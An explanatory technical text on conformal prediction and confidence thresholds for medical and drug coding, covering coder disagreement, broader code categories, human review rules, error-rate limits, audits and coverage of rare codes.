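Sometimes nobody can answer a coder's question. In an old clinical trial, for example, the patients may be impossible to reach and the staff may have moved on. The coder can still search the rest of the record for the dose or the illness being treated. If that fails, storing the whole list of possible codes or a broader category is better than storing a guess that later users will take for a fact.

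### When coders disagree

Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN*, list the coding problems they found in the arthritis and lupus trials. The clearest case of disagreement is the contraceptive Anovlar, whose three codes within one study were:

- G03AA, for contraceptives with a fixed combination of two hormones
- G03AB, for contraceptives whose hormone doses change during the cycle
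- G03FA, for fixed combinations of the same types of hormone with uses other than contraception

Other studies differed from each other as well, with one using G03FA and another G03AA.

The route was the same each time, so asking about it would not help here. Some of the codes may be mistakes. Others may reflect a real question about whether, under the rules, a coder should classify a drug by what the product is for or by why this patient took it. The same question applies to the gynaecological code for methotrexate.

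Somebody with authority over the coding has to answer that question once, write the answer down and correct the old entries. Until then, a list with G03AA and G03FA accurately reflects how people have coded Anovlar, but it gives coders no way to choose between the two, and they have to spend time on the choice for every new record.

Different causes can occur together. A record might name a product with inconsistent past codes and also omit the reason for treatment. The coding rule should then be settled first, because it determines whether the missing reason matters.

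### Coverage when the reference code is uncertain

Measured coverage depends on who decided which code was right. Seedat and colleagues used the code that coders had assigned most often to each combination of drug and route. This is a sensible way to remove occasional mistakes, but it also removes any record of disagreement among coders.

In an invented example, coders entered Anovlar 100 times and chose G03AA 50 times, G03FA 30 times and G03AB 20 times. The reference is then G03AA for all 100 entries. A system that returns only G03AA has perfect coverage of the reference but matches only half of the coders' decisions.

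Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, distinguish these two kinds of coverage. Voted coverage counts how often the set contains the most popular label. Aggregated coverage gives each set credit for the share of expert opinion it includes:

aggregated coverage for one record = sum of the expert shares of all codes in the set

For Anovlar, a set with G03AA alone scores 0.5, a set with G03AA and G03FA scores 0.8, and a set with all three codes scores 1. The system's aggregated coverage is the average score over all records.

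The difference was large in their main test, which used photographs of skin problems and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible for each patient. The researchers set a target of 73% to match the accuracy of the underlying model's top three answers. When they calibrated on the most popular label, the sets reached the target for that label, but aggregated coverage was 62%.

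Their remedy changes the calibration records and leaves the model alone:

1. For each calibration record, convert the experts' opinions into shares that add up to 1.
2. Draw several labels at random for that record, with each label's chance equal to its share.
3. Treat every draw as a separate calibration example and find the cut-off from all of them together.

Ten draws for each of 199 records give the system 1,990 probabilities. With an alpha of 0.10, the system includes any code whose probability is at least the 191st lowest of these.

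If the system draws one label per record, the usual guarantee of 1 − alpha holds. Drawing more labels makes the cut-off less dependent on luck, but labels drawn from the same record are not independent examples, so the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2 × alpha (80% in this example). Coverage in the researchers' tests still stayed close to the full target. A second version of the method sets aside some calibration records for a correction, which brings the guarantee almost back to 1 − alpha.

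On the skin data, the method reached 73% aggregated coverage, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The longer sets had a medical purpose, because sets calibrated on the most popular label could omit serious conditions, including melanoma, that some experts considered plausible.

The value of a longer list of codes depends on why experts disagree. Dermatologists often disagree because a photograph isn't enough to determine what the patient has, so the minority view may be correct. But coders may disagree because one of them overlooked a rule, and calibrating on all their choices would then add known mistakes to the lists. A department should therefore settle its rules first, have several coders independently code a sample of records, and use the method of Stutz and colleagues for the disagreement that remains. Even then, the guarantee covers what the coders would choose,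 which may differ from what the patient took or had.

### Short lists that are wrong and long lists with unlikely codes

A single code is right when the record contains the deciding facts, the rules point to one code, and the system has been accurate on similar records. "Acetylcysteine eye drops" meets the first two conditions. A list has only one code when every other code falls below the cut-off. This also happens when a model is confidently wrong, so a list of one code doesn't establish any of the three conditions.

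Unfamiliar input is a common source of such errors. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) trained three image classifiers to sort cells from cervical smears into four categories. They then gave the classifiers images of bone marrow, which fit none of the four categories. The sets became longer for only one classifier. When the researchers instead added visual noise to the cervical images, the sets became longer only for a different classifier.

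The same could happen with drug names. Seedat and colleagues found traditional Japanese medicines in the trials, such as Goshakusan and Epikajutsuto, that have no standard ATC code. A language model may match such a name to a familiar drug and return a single code with high confidence. A simple safeguard is to look up every name in a product dictionary first and send those without a match to an expert, however few codes the model returns.

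When a department has several experts, the list of codes can help choose which ones to consult. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) proposes an algorithm that makes this choice using the labels in the set. Its classifications were more accurate than those from simpler ways of choosing experts. A coding department could start with a basic rule, such as sending a list of cancer codes to the coder who knows oncology.

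Long lists can also mislead by including codes that no expert would consider. Hagos and colleagues compared their prediction sets with the labels of four experts on 438 images of cervical cells. The experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At an alpha of 0.05, the sets contained the majority label for 89% to 98% of images, depending on the classifier and the conformal score. But they exactly matched the labels the four experts used for only 18% to 34% of images.

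The combination with the longest sets averaged 2.47 of the four possible labels. On average, 37% of the labels in those sets were ones no expert had chosen. The combination with the shortest sets averaged 1.60 labels and left out about a third of the labels the experts had used. Set length was also a poor guide to whether the labels matched the experts'. One combination returned the same number of labels as the experts for 93% of images, but exactly the same labels for only 29%.

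Exact agreement is a stricter standard than conformal prediction aims to meet, but the researchers' warning still applies to coding. If a list contains the right code, a user may assume the others are plausible too. A department should therefore measure coverage and also ask experienced coders to mark the unlikely codes on a sample of lists.

### Returning a broader category

In a classification with levels, a system that cannot choose between two related codes can instead return the group that contains both. Someone who needs only the group can use this answer without reading through a list.

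*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) shows how to return categories of codes with a coverage guarantee. The user sets the maximum number of categories in an answer. The system looks for a set of categories whose codes have a combined probability above a required total. If several sets qualify, it picks the one that contains the fewest codes.

Calibration sets the required total by starting with a very high value and lowering it in small steps. At each step, the method counts the calibration records whose correct code lies outside the returned categories. When there are too many, it stops and uses the last value that passed. The steps are needed because a small change in the required total can switch the answer to a different part of the tree, so coverage does not change smoothly.

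For example, suppose a model coding Anovlar gives G03AA a probability of 0.52, G03AB 0.22 and G03FA 0.17, with the remaining 0.09 on codes outside G03. The groups are real, but the probabilities are invented.

| Required total | Categories allowed | Answer | Fourth-level codes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | G03A, hormonal contraceptives | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2 | G03AA and G03AB | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | G03, sex hormones and related drugs | More than 20 |
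| 0.90 | 2 | G03A and G03FA | 5 |
| 0.90 | 3 | G03AA, G03AB and G03FA | 3 |

With a total of 0.70, G03A is a useful answer for anyone counting contraceptives. With 0.90, a single category has to include almost every kind of sex hormone, so the list of three codes is much more informative.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they asked a language model for the year a building was completed. An ordinary prediction set contained six separate years. A single interval had to run from 1979 to 2019, 41 years in all. With four pieces allowed, the set contained 1979, 1997, 2007 and the interval from 2015 to 2019. The method met its coverage targets on this task and on the others they tried, which included images, program code and emotions in text. They did not test it on medical codes.

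ALIGN's main weakness is that its options often don't include the right code. Broader categories could help, because the options often included another code from the right group. The table gives the percentage of distinct drugs for which at least one option was right at each ATC level.

| Model and trials | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arthritis | 93.8 | 88.9 | 84.6 | 79.2 |
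| GPT-4o-mini, lupus | 92.0 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o, arthritis | 94.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o, lupus | 94.7 | 90.3 | 87.2 | 84.3 |

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini can reach 90% coverage at level 4. GPT-4o could just reach it at level 2 if its answer included the groups that contain nearly all its options. GPT-4o-mini could reach it only at level 1, where an answer is as vague as "alimentary tract and metabolism".

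Whether a broader category is good enough depends on what the code is for. A researcher who wants to know how many trial patients took a hormonal contraceptive can use G03A. A weekly count of deaths from circulatory disease needs only the ICD-10 chapter. An American insurance claim needs a complete code, so a hospital can bill I11.0 or I11.9 but not I11.

Drug safety work usually needs specific terms as well, because a rise in one reaction can disappear in the total for a whole organ class. Related terms may not even share a broader category. MedDRA puts "hyperkalaemia" under metabolism and nutrition disorders but "blood potassium increased" under investigations, and ATC puts the codes for acetylcysteine in three different main groups. In both cases, a short list of codes is a better answer than a broader category.

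A database should keep the broader categories a model returns separate from codes for "unspecified" conditions. An unspecified code normally means that the doctor gave no further detail. When a model returns a broader category, the detail may be in the record, and a person or a better model may be able to use it later.

### Do people choose better with a list?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that prediction sets help people. The researchers ran a randomised experiment with 450 paid volunteers from the general public and published their analysis plan in advance. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, another saw the model's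 three most probable answers, and the third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the error rates of the two kinds of list, so any advantage of the conformal sets must have come from their varying length or smaller average size.

The table gives the effect on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

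| Task | Model's top answer right | Average conformal set | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 20 choices | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions, 10 choices | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name, 10 choices | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant, but the sets did not consistently save time. People with conformal sets were clearly faster on the name task, while the group without help was fastest on the emotion task. Reading and comparing the suggestions can take as much time as the shorter list of choices saves.

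The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up with 50 more people, the researchers lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Most of the drop came from having fewer single-answer sets. With sets fixed at three answers, accuracy was 55.4%.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people given sets did worse than the model's top answer alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, they would have scored about 67% by always accepting the top answer, eight points more than with the sets. Second, for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people given sets tended to do worse than people without help.

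The experiment also had no group that saw only the top answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) included one in a large online experiment, with less favourable results. On easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the top answer or a fixed number of answers. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short. For routine drug names, then, showing one suggested code may work as well as showing a set.

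A more basic problem, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, is that a plain set doesn't show which of its codes is most likely. With the minimum probability of 0.18 from the earlier example, a set looks the same whether its two codes have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.19 or 0.41 and 0.40. A coder should treat these records differently but can't tell them apart. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's order and probabilities from their volunteers, so their results may understate how much a ranked list can help. A coding tool should at least list the codes from most to least likely, and it should show the probabilities only if someone has checked that they are calibrated.

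Hullman and colleagues also describe two ways people use a set. Some decide on an answer first and then check whether the set contains it. Others use the set from the start to narrow the choice. The second way is probably faster for a coder, but it is riskier when the set omits the right code. If coverage is 90% and a coder always chooses from the set, the coder's accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Coders may also know things the model does not, for example from a letter elsewhere in the patient's file, and Hullman and colleagues show that relying on even a well-calibrated model can then lead to worse decisions.

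Volunteers in the Cresswell experiment seemed to trust the sets about as much as they should. On the object task, where they were told to expect coverage of 94%, they chose an answer from the set 95% of the time. But they practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after every response. A coder who rarely learns which codes were wrong has much less chance to learn how far to trust the sets.

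Clinicians are known to over-rely on suggestions, and hiding the doubtful ones only partly solves the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some worked alone, some saw every AI prediction, and some saw all except those the researchers withheld as potentially harmful. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from over-reliance overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. The researchers decided what to withhold by comparing each prediction with the correct answer, which a hospital does not yet have for a new patient.

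A coding tool that leaves the suggestion field blank for doubtful records could have a similar effect if coders take the blank to mean there is nothing to code. A visible request for review would be safer. Before adopting any of these displays, a department can test them on records that two coders have already coded independently. In the test, some coders would see a ranked list, some a single suggestion and some no suggestion. The test should include enough records with wrong suggestions to measure how often coders accept them.

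## Which codes can be accepted without review?

A department can accept a code without review if it knows how often similar codes are wrong and finds that rate acceptable. One simple rule is to accept every single-code set and send longer sets to a person. However, 90% coverage does not guarantee that 90% of the codes accepted under this rule are right.

### The error rate of single-code sets

Coverage is averaged over all records, so with an alpha of 0.10, the 100 or so misses allowed in 1,000 records could all fall among the single-code sets. In that case, 12.5% of the accepted codes would be wrong if there were 800 single-code sets, and 25% if there were 400.

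A wrong single code is always a miss, so wrong single codes cannot make up more than alpha of all records. Dividing by the share of records that have a single code gives the limit:

highest error rate among single-code sets = alpha / share of records with a single code

| Records with a single code | Limit at an alpha of 0.10 | Limit at an alpha of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
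| 60% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 12.5% |

These are worst cases. If all the misses fall in longer or empty sets, every code returned alone is correct. But there is reason to expect the error rate to rise when a department keeps only the short sets. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) points out that a set containing every possible code cannot miss, so setting such sets aside removes only successes.

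The Portuguese death certificates show that a real system could come close to the limit. The model's first choice was right for 80.6% of certificates, and most sets had one code. The study did not report the exact share of single-code sets, but if it was 90%, at least 9.4% of all certificates must have received a single code that was wrong. The error rate among single-code sets would then have been between 10.4% and 11.1%.

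Lowering alpha reduces the limit but leaves fewer records with a single code, so the two have to be set together. Gazin and colleagues do this by finding, for each record, the smallest alpha at which no more than one code remains. Suppose a department wants at most 5% errors among the records it accepts, and 600 of its 1,000 new records have a single code at an alpha of 0.03. About 30 of the 1,000 sets may miss the correct code at that alpha. Even if all 30 are among the 600, the error rate is 5%, so the department can accept those 600. At an alpha of 0.04, it would need 800 such records. In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) look for the rule that accepts the most records under the same kind of limit.

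Without a correction, the shortcut can be too lax or too strict. *Act or Defer*, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, compares standard conformal prediction with StratCP, a method that directly limits errors among the selected cases. Both had an error limit of 5%. In identifying brain tumours with a particular mutation, standard conformal prediction was wrong on 9.6% of the cases it selected, and StratCP on 4.6%. On a task with 39 eye conditions, standard conformal prediction selected only 97.5 patients on average, with 4.0% errors, while StratCP selected 119.2, with 4.8% errors.

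### Limiting the share of wrong codes

The false discovery rate is the share of wrong codes among those accepted without review, averaged over repeated batches. A batch with no accepted codes counts as zero. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, describe a way to keep this rate below a chosen limit. Applied to coding, it needs records with known codes, a model that gives one code per record, and a confidence score. With 999 calibration records, 1,000 new ones and a limit of 5%, it runs as follows:

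1. For each new record, count the calibration records on which the model was wrong and at least as confident.
2. Add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the record's p-value.
3. Sort the new records by p-value, lowest first.
4. Find the largest number k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than 0.05 × k / 1,000, and accept the first k codes.

If 29 wrong calibration codes had a confidence of 0.93 or more, a new record with a confidence of 0.93 gets a p-value of 0.03. This p-value estimates the share of all records that would be both accepted and wrong with a cut-off at 0.93, which is about 30 in 1,000. If 600 of 1,000 new records have a p-value of 0.03 or less, the estimated 30 errors are 5% of the accepted codes, and the batch passes.

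As with prediction sets, the guarantee requires exchangeable records but not a good confidence score. If the score is poor, the method accepts few codes. Gui and colleagues improve the score by training a small separate model to predict which answers are right, using coded records kept out of the calibration set. They tested the method on question answering and computer-generated X-ray reports.

With a batch of one record, the false discovery rate is the chance that the record is both accepted and wrong. Keeping that chance below 5% has the same weakness as accepting single-code sets, because the error rate among accepted codes can still be much higher than 5%. A department that codes records as they arrive should therefore collect them into large batches or use a fixed cut-off with a margin, described below.

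The records left for review are harder than average, so prediction sets calibrated on all records may contain the right code less often than the target rate for these records. StratCP corrects this by applying its acceptance rule to the calibration records, then setting the cut-off for the prediction sets using only the ones the rule would have sent for review.

### Drug labels and radiology reports

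In the March 2026 version of their study, Shrestha and Kim set a limit of this kind for the terms that language models extracted from drug labels and X-ray reports. The study shows how an acceptance rule behaves on language model output, but it covers extraction rather than coding. A system can extract "hypertensive heart disease" correctly and still give it the wrong ICD-10 code.

The researchers converted the geometric mean of each term's token probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the values close to 1, where most terms lie. They then split the terms at random into two halves. On the calibration half, they chose the lowest confidence cut-off that kept the share of wrong terms among those accepted within the limit. They checked the result on the other half.

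On the drug labels, only 2.3% of the 110,664 scored terms were wrong, so with a single cut-off for all sections and a limit of 3% or higher, the rule accepted practically everything. At a limit of 1%, it accepted nothing. Separate cut-offs with a limit of 5% gave a very different picture:

| Label section | Terms | Calibration error | Sent for review | Accepted terms right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
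| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0.012 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0.018 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 0.055 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 0.041 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Use in children | 1,954 | 0.214 | 100% | None accepted |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Use in older people | 468 | 0.007 | 0% | 100% |

The single cut-off would have accepted the terms on use in children without review, although about a quarter of them were wrong. They made up less than 2% of all terms but about 20% of the errors. So even when the overall error rate is low, there can be a section that a person should always read.

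GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections, including drug interactions, but three in five terms in that section still needed review, with a confidence cut-off of about 0.99997. Underconfidence on average is little evidence of whether the model scores its wrong terms lower than its right ones, and a cut-off that close to 1 is sensitive to rounding.

On the radiology reports, where both models were overconfident, a limit of 10% and separate cut-offs for each type of term gave these results:

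| Type of term | GPT-4.1, right before filtering | GPT-4.1, sent for review | Llama 4 Maverick, right before filtering | Llama 4 Maverick, sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 83.4% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 41.4% |
| Finding present | 82.7% | 52.1% | 90.5% | 0.2% |
| Finding absent | 83.3% | 62.6% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Finding uncertain | 30.5% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |

The gap between the models comes partly from Llama's better confidence scores, but much of it comes from the accuracy of the terms they proposed. For findings that were present or absent, fewer than 10% of Llama's terms were wrong before filtering, so there was almost nothing to filter out. The models had similar F1 scores, but F1 also rewards finding more terms, and GPT-4.1 found more.

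With one cut-off for all types and a limit of 10%, the share sent for review was 59.3% for GPT-4.1 and 19.6% for Llama. Tightening the limit to 5% raised both shares to 100%, while loosening it to 15% lowered them to 41.7% for GPT-4.1 and 0.2% for Llama.

In a July 2026 chapter with the same title, Shrestha and Kim report much lower rejection rates, between 9% and 13%. The chapter's abstract describes a guarantee on coverage, not on the false discovery rate, so those figures do not show how much review is needed to keep wrong terms below 10%.

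The same group had already applied the approach to patient records. In *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 visits from 898 practices with three record systems. They also aimed to keep the expected share of wrong items among accepted extractions below a chosen level, and again used a language model as the judge. If the judge misses the same errors as the extracting model, the true error rate is higher than the measured one.

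### Why a fitted cut-off can miss its target

The single cut-off on the radiology reports missed its 90% target for both models, with 87.6% of accepted terms right for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama. Such misses are likely because the procedure tries many cut-offs on the calibration half and keeps the loosest one with an observed error rate of 10% or less. Several nearby cut-offs may have a true error rate of 11% or 12%, and if one of them happens to have an observed rate of 10% or less in this half, the procedure picks it. Its error rate on new data will then tend to be close to the true 11% or 12%.

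A safer rule asks for an observed error rate clearly below the limit. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, calculate the margin with the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. If w of the m calibration answers that pass a cut-off are wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w. Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With δ at 0.05 and a limit of 5%, a cut-off passes only if the number of wrong codes is no higher than this:

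| Calibration codes above the cut-off | Most that may be wrong | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% |

Based on the published figures, roughly 600 of GPT-4.1's radiology terms were above the cut-off in each half. The rule Shrestha and Kim used would have allowed 60 of them to be wrong. A Clopper–Pearson margin would have allowed 47, or 7.8%, so more terms would have gone to review.

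The margin covers one cut-off fixed in advance. Testing 20 cut-offs and keeping the loosest that passes gives 20 chances of a lucky result. *I-CALM* (2026), which applies this kind of bound to models' stated confidence, describes two remedies. The first is to divide δ by the number of cut-offs, so that each of the 20 is tested with δ at 0.0025. The second is to test the cut-offs in an order chosen beforehand and stop at the first failure, which usually wastes less of the data.

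Care is also needed because Shrestha and Kim rely on a theory that assumes errors never rise as the cut-off gets stricter. The share of wrong codes among accepted ones can rise, because a stricter cut-off can remove proportionally more right codes than wrong ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) instead uses a limit that holds only approximately, but becomes more accurate as the calibration set grows.

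Wang and colleagues found that their method kept more correct answers than the one by Gui and colleagues, but the two guarantees differ. A Clopper–Pearson cut-off keeps the true error rate below the limit for at least 95% of calibration sets, and it works on records that arrive one at a time. The method of Gui and colleagues keeps the average error rate over many batches below the limit. The fixed cut-off is easier to run and to explain to an auditor in daily coding, while the batch method suits a one-off project such as recoding an archive of old trials.

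### When a check is worth its cost

A limit such as 5% should be based on the consequences of an error. In an invented example, a review costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $40. If p is the chance that the code is wrong, accepting it without review costs $40 × p on average. Review is worthwhile when that exceeds $2, which happens when p is above 5%.

This assumes that reviewers find every error and never change a correct code to a wrong one. If they catch only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 2 / (40 × 0.8), or 6.25%. If they also make 2% of correct codes wrong, it rises to about 8.5%. Fewer codes are then worth reviewing, even though the codes are no more accurate.

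The cost of an error varies much more than the cost of a review. If a mistake only moves a drug to a neighbouring group in a rough count and costs 4, a department should review the code when its chance of error is above 50%. If a mistake could hide a serious side effect and costs 400, the threshold is 0.5%, and few systems produce any codes whose chance of error can be shown to be that low.

Set size doesn't determine p. If a code needs a probability of at least 0.18 to enter the set, as in the acetylcysteine example, a code with probability 0.96 forms a single-code set, but so does a code with probability 0.60 when eight others have 0.05 each. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected loss is 1.6 for accepting the first code and 16 for accepting the second.

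An accurate error rate for all single-code sets is not enough to decide which to accept, because it is an average, and some sets may be much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose 4% of 1,000 single-code sets are wrong. Applied to that average, the cost rule favours accepting them all, at an expected cost of 1,600 (40 errors at 40 each). But if 900 of the sets have a 1% chance of error and the other 100 have a 31% chance, reviewing only those 100 costs 200, and the 9 errors expected among the rest cost 360, for a total of 560.

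In the same example, the full group of 1,000 is within a 5% false discovery rate limit because the many safe codes make up for the risky ones. A department that uses such a limit should still review any accepted group it can identify as riskier than its cost threshold.

To estimate p, the department can group coded records by confidence and count the errors in each group. It needs several hundred records per group to tell a 3% error rate from a 7% one. These records should be different from the ones it used to choose the groups.

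### Set size, top probability and entropy

The three usual signals for review often agree, but they can rank the same records differently. The records below are invented, and each set again includes every code with a probability of at least 0.18.

| Record | Probabilities | Codes in set | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 and eight codes at 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.17 |
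| C | 0.78 and 0.22 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.96 and 0.04 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

A coder who has time to review two records and chooses them by set size would review A and C. B would go unreviewed, though its code has a 40% chance of being wrong if the probabilities are calibrated. Choosing by either top probability or entropy would select A and B instead.

If a coder has time to review only one record, choosing the one with the lowest top probability gives A, and choosing the one with the highest entropy gives B. A is the better choice because its first code is more likely to be wrong. Entropy also depends on how widely the remaining probability is spread, which is a better guide to how long the coder will need to search than to whether the first code is right.

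Top probability is therefore the natural signal for deciding whether to accept one code. Entropy can still work well, as ALIGN's deferral test showed for drug names. Set size is the crudest of the three because most records have one of a few sizes, and it can't rank records of the same size. The set itself is more useful after the decision to review, when the coder needs a list of possible codes.

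A cut-off for any of these signals is specific to one model. *Agreement Is Not Quality (2026)* compared models that labelled teaching material, a task with a fixed list of categories but no medical content. For Claude Opus, agreement was 54 percentage points higher on high-confidence labels than on low-confidence ones. GPT-4o's confidence was also informative but never exceeded 0.9, so a rule that accepts labels above 0.9 would have sent all of its labels to people for review.

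Better calibration can also change how much a fixed rule accepts. *RadAnnotate* (2026) used confidence to decide which machine annotations of radiology text needed human review. Confidence was useful for this, since the annotations sent for review were consistently worse than the accepted ones. After the researchers calibrated the scores, the system accepted 20% less, and the average match with the reference rose from 0.865 to 0.890.

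Some systems combine several signals. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) has four to eight models label the same text and calculates a risk score of 0.6 × (1 − average confidence) + 0.4 × disagreement. Texts that score below 0.25 are accepted automatically, those from 0.25 to 0.45 get a light review, and the rest get a full one. For medicine, the paper recommends "tightening" the automatic limit to 0.35, but a higher limit would let more texts skip review. A coding department should set the weights and limits using its own records.

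To compare signals fairly, the department can sort the same coded records by each signal and count the wrong codes in the 70% ranked safest. The signal with the fewest errors in that group is the one to use.

### When there are too few reviewers

A department that flags 400 of its 1,000 new records a day for review would need nearly seven coders to check them, at the Scottish rate of about 60 cases per coder per day. Three coders could check 180.

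It should choose those 180 by expected saving per minute, not only by the chance of error. In the example above, checking a drug name with a 10% chance of error takes one minute and saves 4 per minute, while checking a discharge summary with a 20% chance of error takes ten minutes and saves 0.8 per minute. The drug name should come first unless errors in discharge summaries are much more expensive.

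The other 220 records are still too risky to accept under the department's own rule. The department can leave them in a queue or release them visibly marked as unchecked. Loosening the cut-off until staff can review every flagged record hides the problem, because the accepted codes then have a higher error rate than the department announced.

Another approach, used in official practice, is to choose some records for review by their subject. The United States codes deaths with MedCoder, a system that combines machine learning with fixed rules and has been in production since June 2022. According to CDC's *MedCoder* page, the machine learning part concentrates on frequent causes of death, while an older rule-based program selects the underlying cause. The system codes more than 85% of deaths automatically, up from 70–75% with the previous system, according to the *MedCoder* entry in the US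 health department's inventory of AI systems. MedCoder rejects complex causes and causes that it often miscodes, and people code or review those.

A list of causes that always go to a person is easy to add to a confidence cut-off, and it catches known kinds of error that the model makes with high confidence. The inventory entry describes one agency's practice and does not set an error limit for others. In drug safety, a CIOMS expert group has produced international guidance on AI, with chapters on human oversight and on matching safeguards to risk. The report came out on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page.

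### Random audits of accepted codes

To learn how many automatically accepted codes are wrong, a department has to check a random sample of them. The share of records coded automatically does not measure this. Checking only the codes that look odd is a good way to find errors, but it cannot show how common they are.

If an audit of 200 accepted codes finds 4 errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is about 4.5%. With 8 errors, the department could not rule out a rate above 5%. An audit of 20 codes is almost useless because a system that is wrong 5% of the time would show no errors in more than a third of such audits.

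*A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* recommends auditing at least 20% of every tier, including the automatic one. For 800 accepted records a day, that is 160 checks, which would take more than two and a half coders at the Scottish rate. A 5% audit needs only 40 checks a day and gives 200 checked codes in a five-day week, enough to notice a large change quickly and a small one over a month or two.

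Auditors should code each record without seeing the system's answer, so that it cannot sway them. Because auditors also make mistakes, a second coder should settle each disagreement. If auditors miscode 5% of records and the system miscodes 2%, they will disagree on about 7%, and counting every disagreement as a system error would more than triple the system's apparent error rate. This check still misses cases in which the auditor and the system make the same mistake, so the department should occasionally have two people code some of the records on which the auditor and the system agreed.

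Audited codes can later be added to the calibration data to balance the harder records that people reviewed, but they need more weight because only a sample of accepted codes is audited. If the department audits 5% of accepted codes and reviews every flagged record, each audited code represents 20 accepted codes.

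## Does the guarantee hold for rare codes, new codes and other hospitals?

The 90% guarantee does not apply to each code separately, and it no longer holds when new records differ from the calibration records. A coding department can reduce both problems, but the remedies lengthen the lists of codes or require more human-coded records.

### Coverage of common and rare codes

Suppose one code accounts for 900 of a hospital's 1,000 drug records, and 50 rare codes account for two records each. The lists contain the right code for 890 of the common records and for 10 of the 100 rare ones. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but coverage for the rare codes is only 10%. If every code counted equally, average coverage would be about 12%.

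*Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) describes how standard conformal prediction reaches its average coverage by covering easy cases well and largely ignoring hard ones. Rare codes tend to be hard because a model gives them low probabilities even when they are right.

Coverage can be uneven even when no class is rare. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) used a single cut-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 roughly balanced classes. Coverage was 89.8% overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

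### A separate cut-off for each code

The direct remedy is to set a separate minimum probability for each code, using only the calibration records for which that code is correct. A new record's list includes every code whose predicted probability reaches its minimum. This guarantees 90% coverage for each code, averaged over possible calibration sets.

Calibrating each code separately requires at least 9 calibration records per code at an alpha of 0.10, or 19 at 0.05. A code with fewer has no usable cut-off, so it goes on every list.

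Most codes in the ALIGN data have too few examples. The table shows how many times each code occurred in the trials that Seedat and colleagues used.

| Classification and level | Lupus, median | Lupus, middle half of codes | Arthritis, median | Arthritis, middle half of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 2 | 1 to 7 | 2 | 1 to 10 |
| MedDRA, organ class | 293 | 145 to 518 | 74 | 44 to 127 |
| MedDRA, second level | 12 | 3 to 42 | 5 | 2 to 13 |
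| MedDRA, third level | 4 | 1 to 12 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

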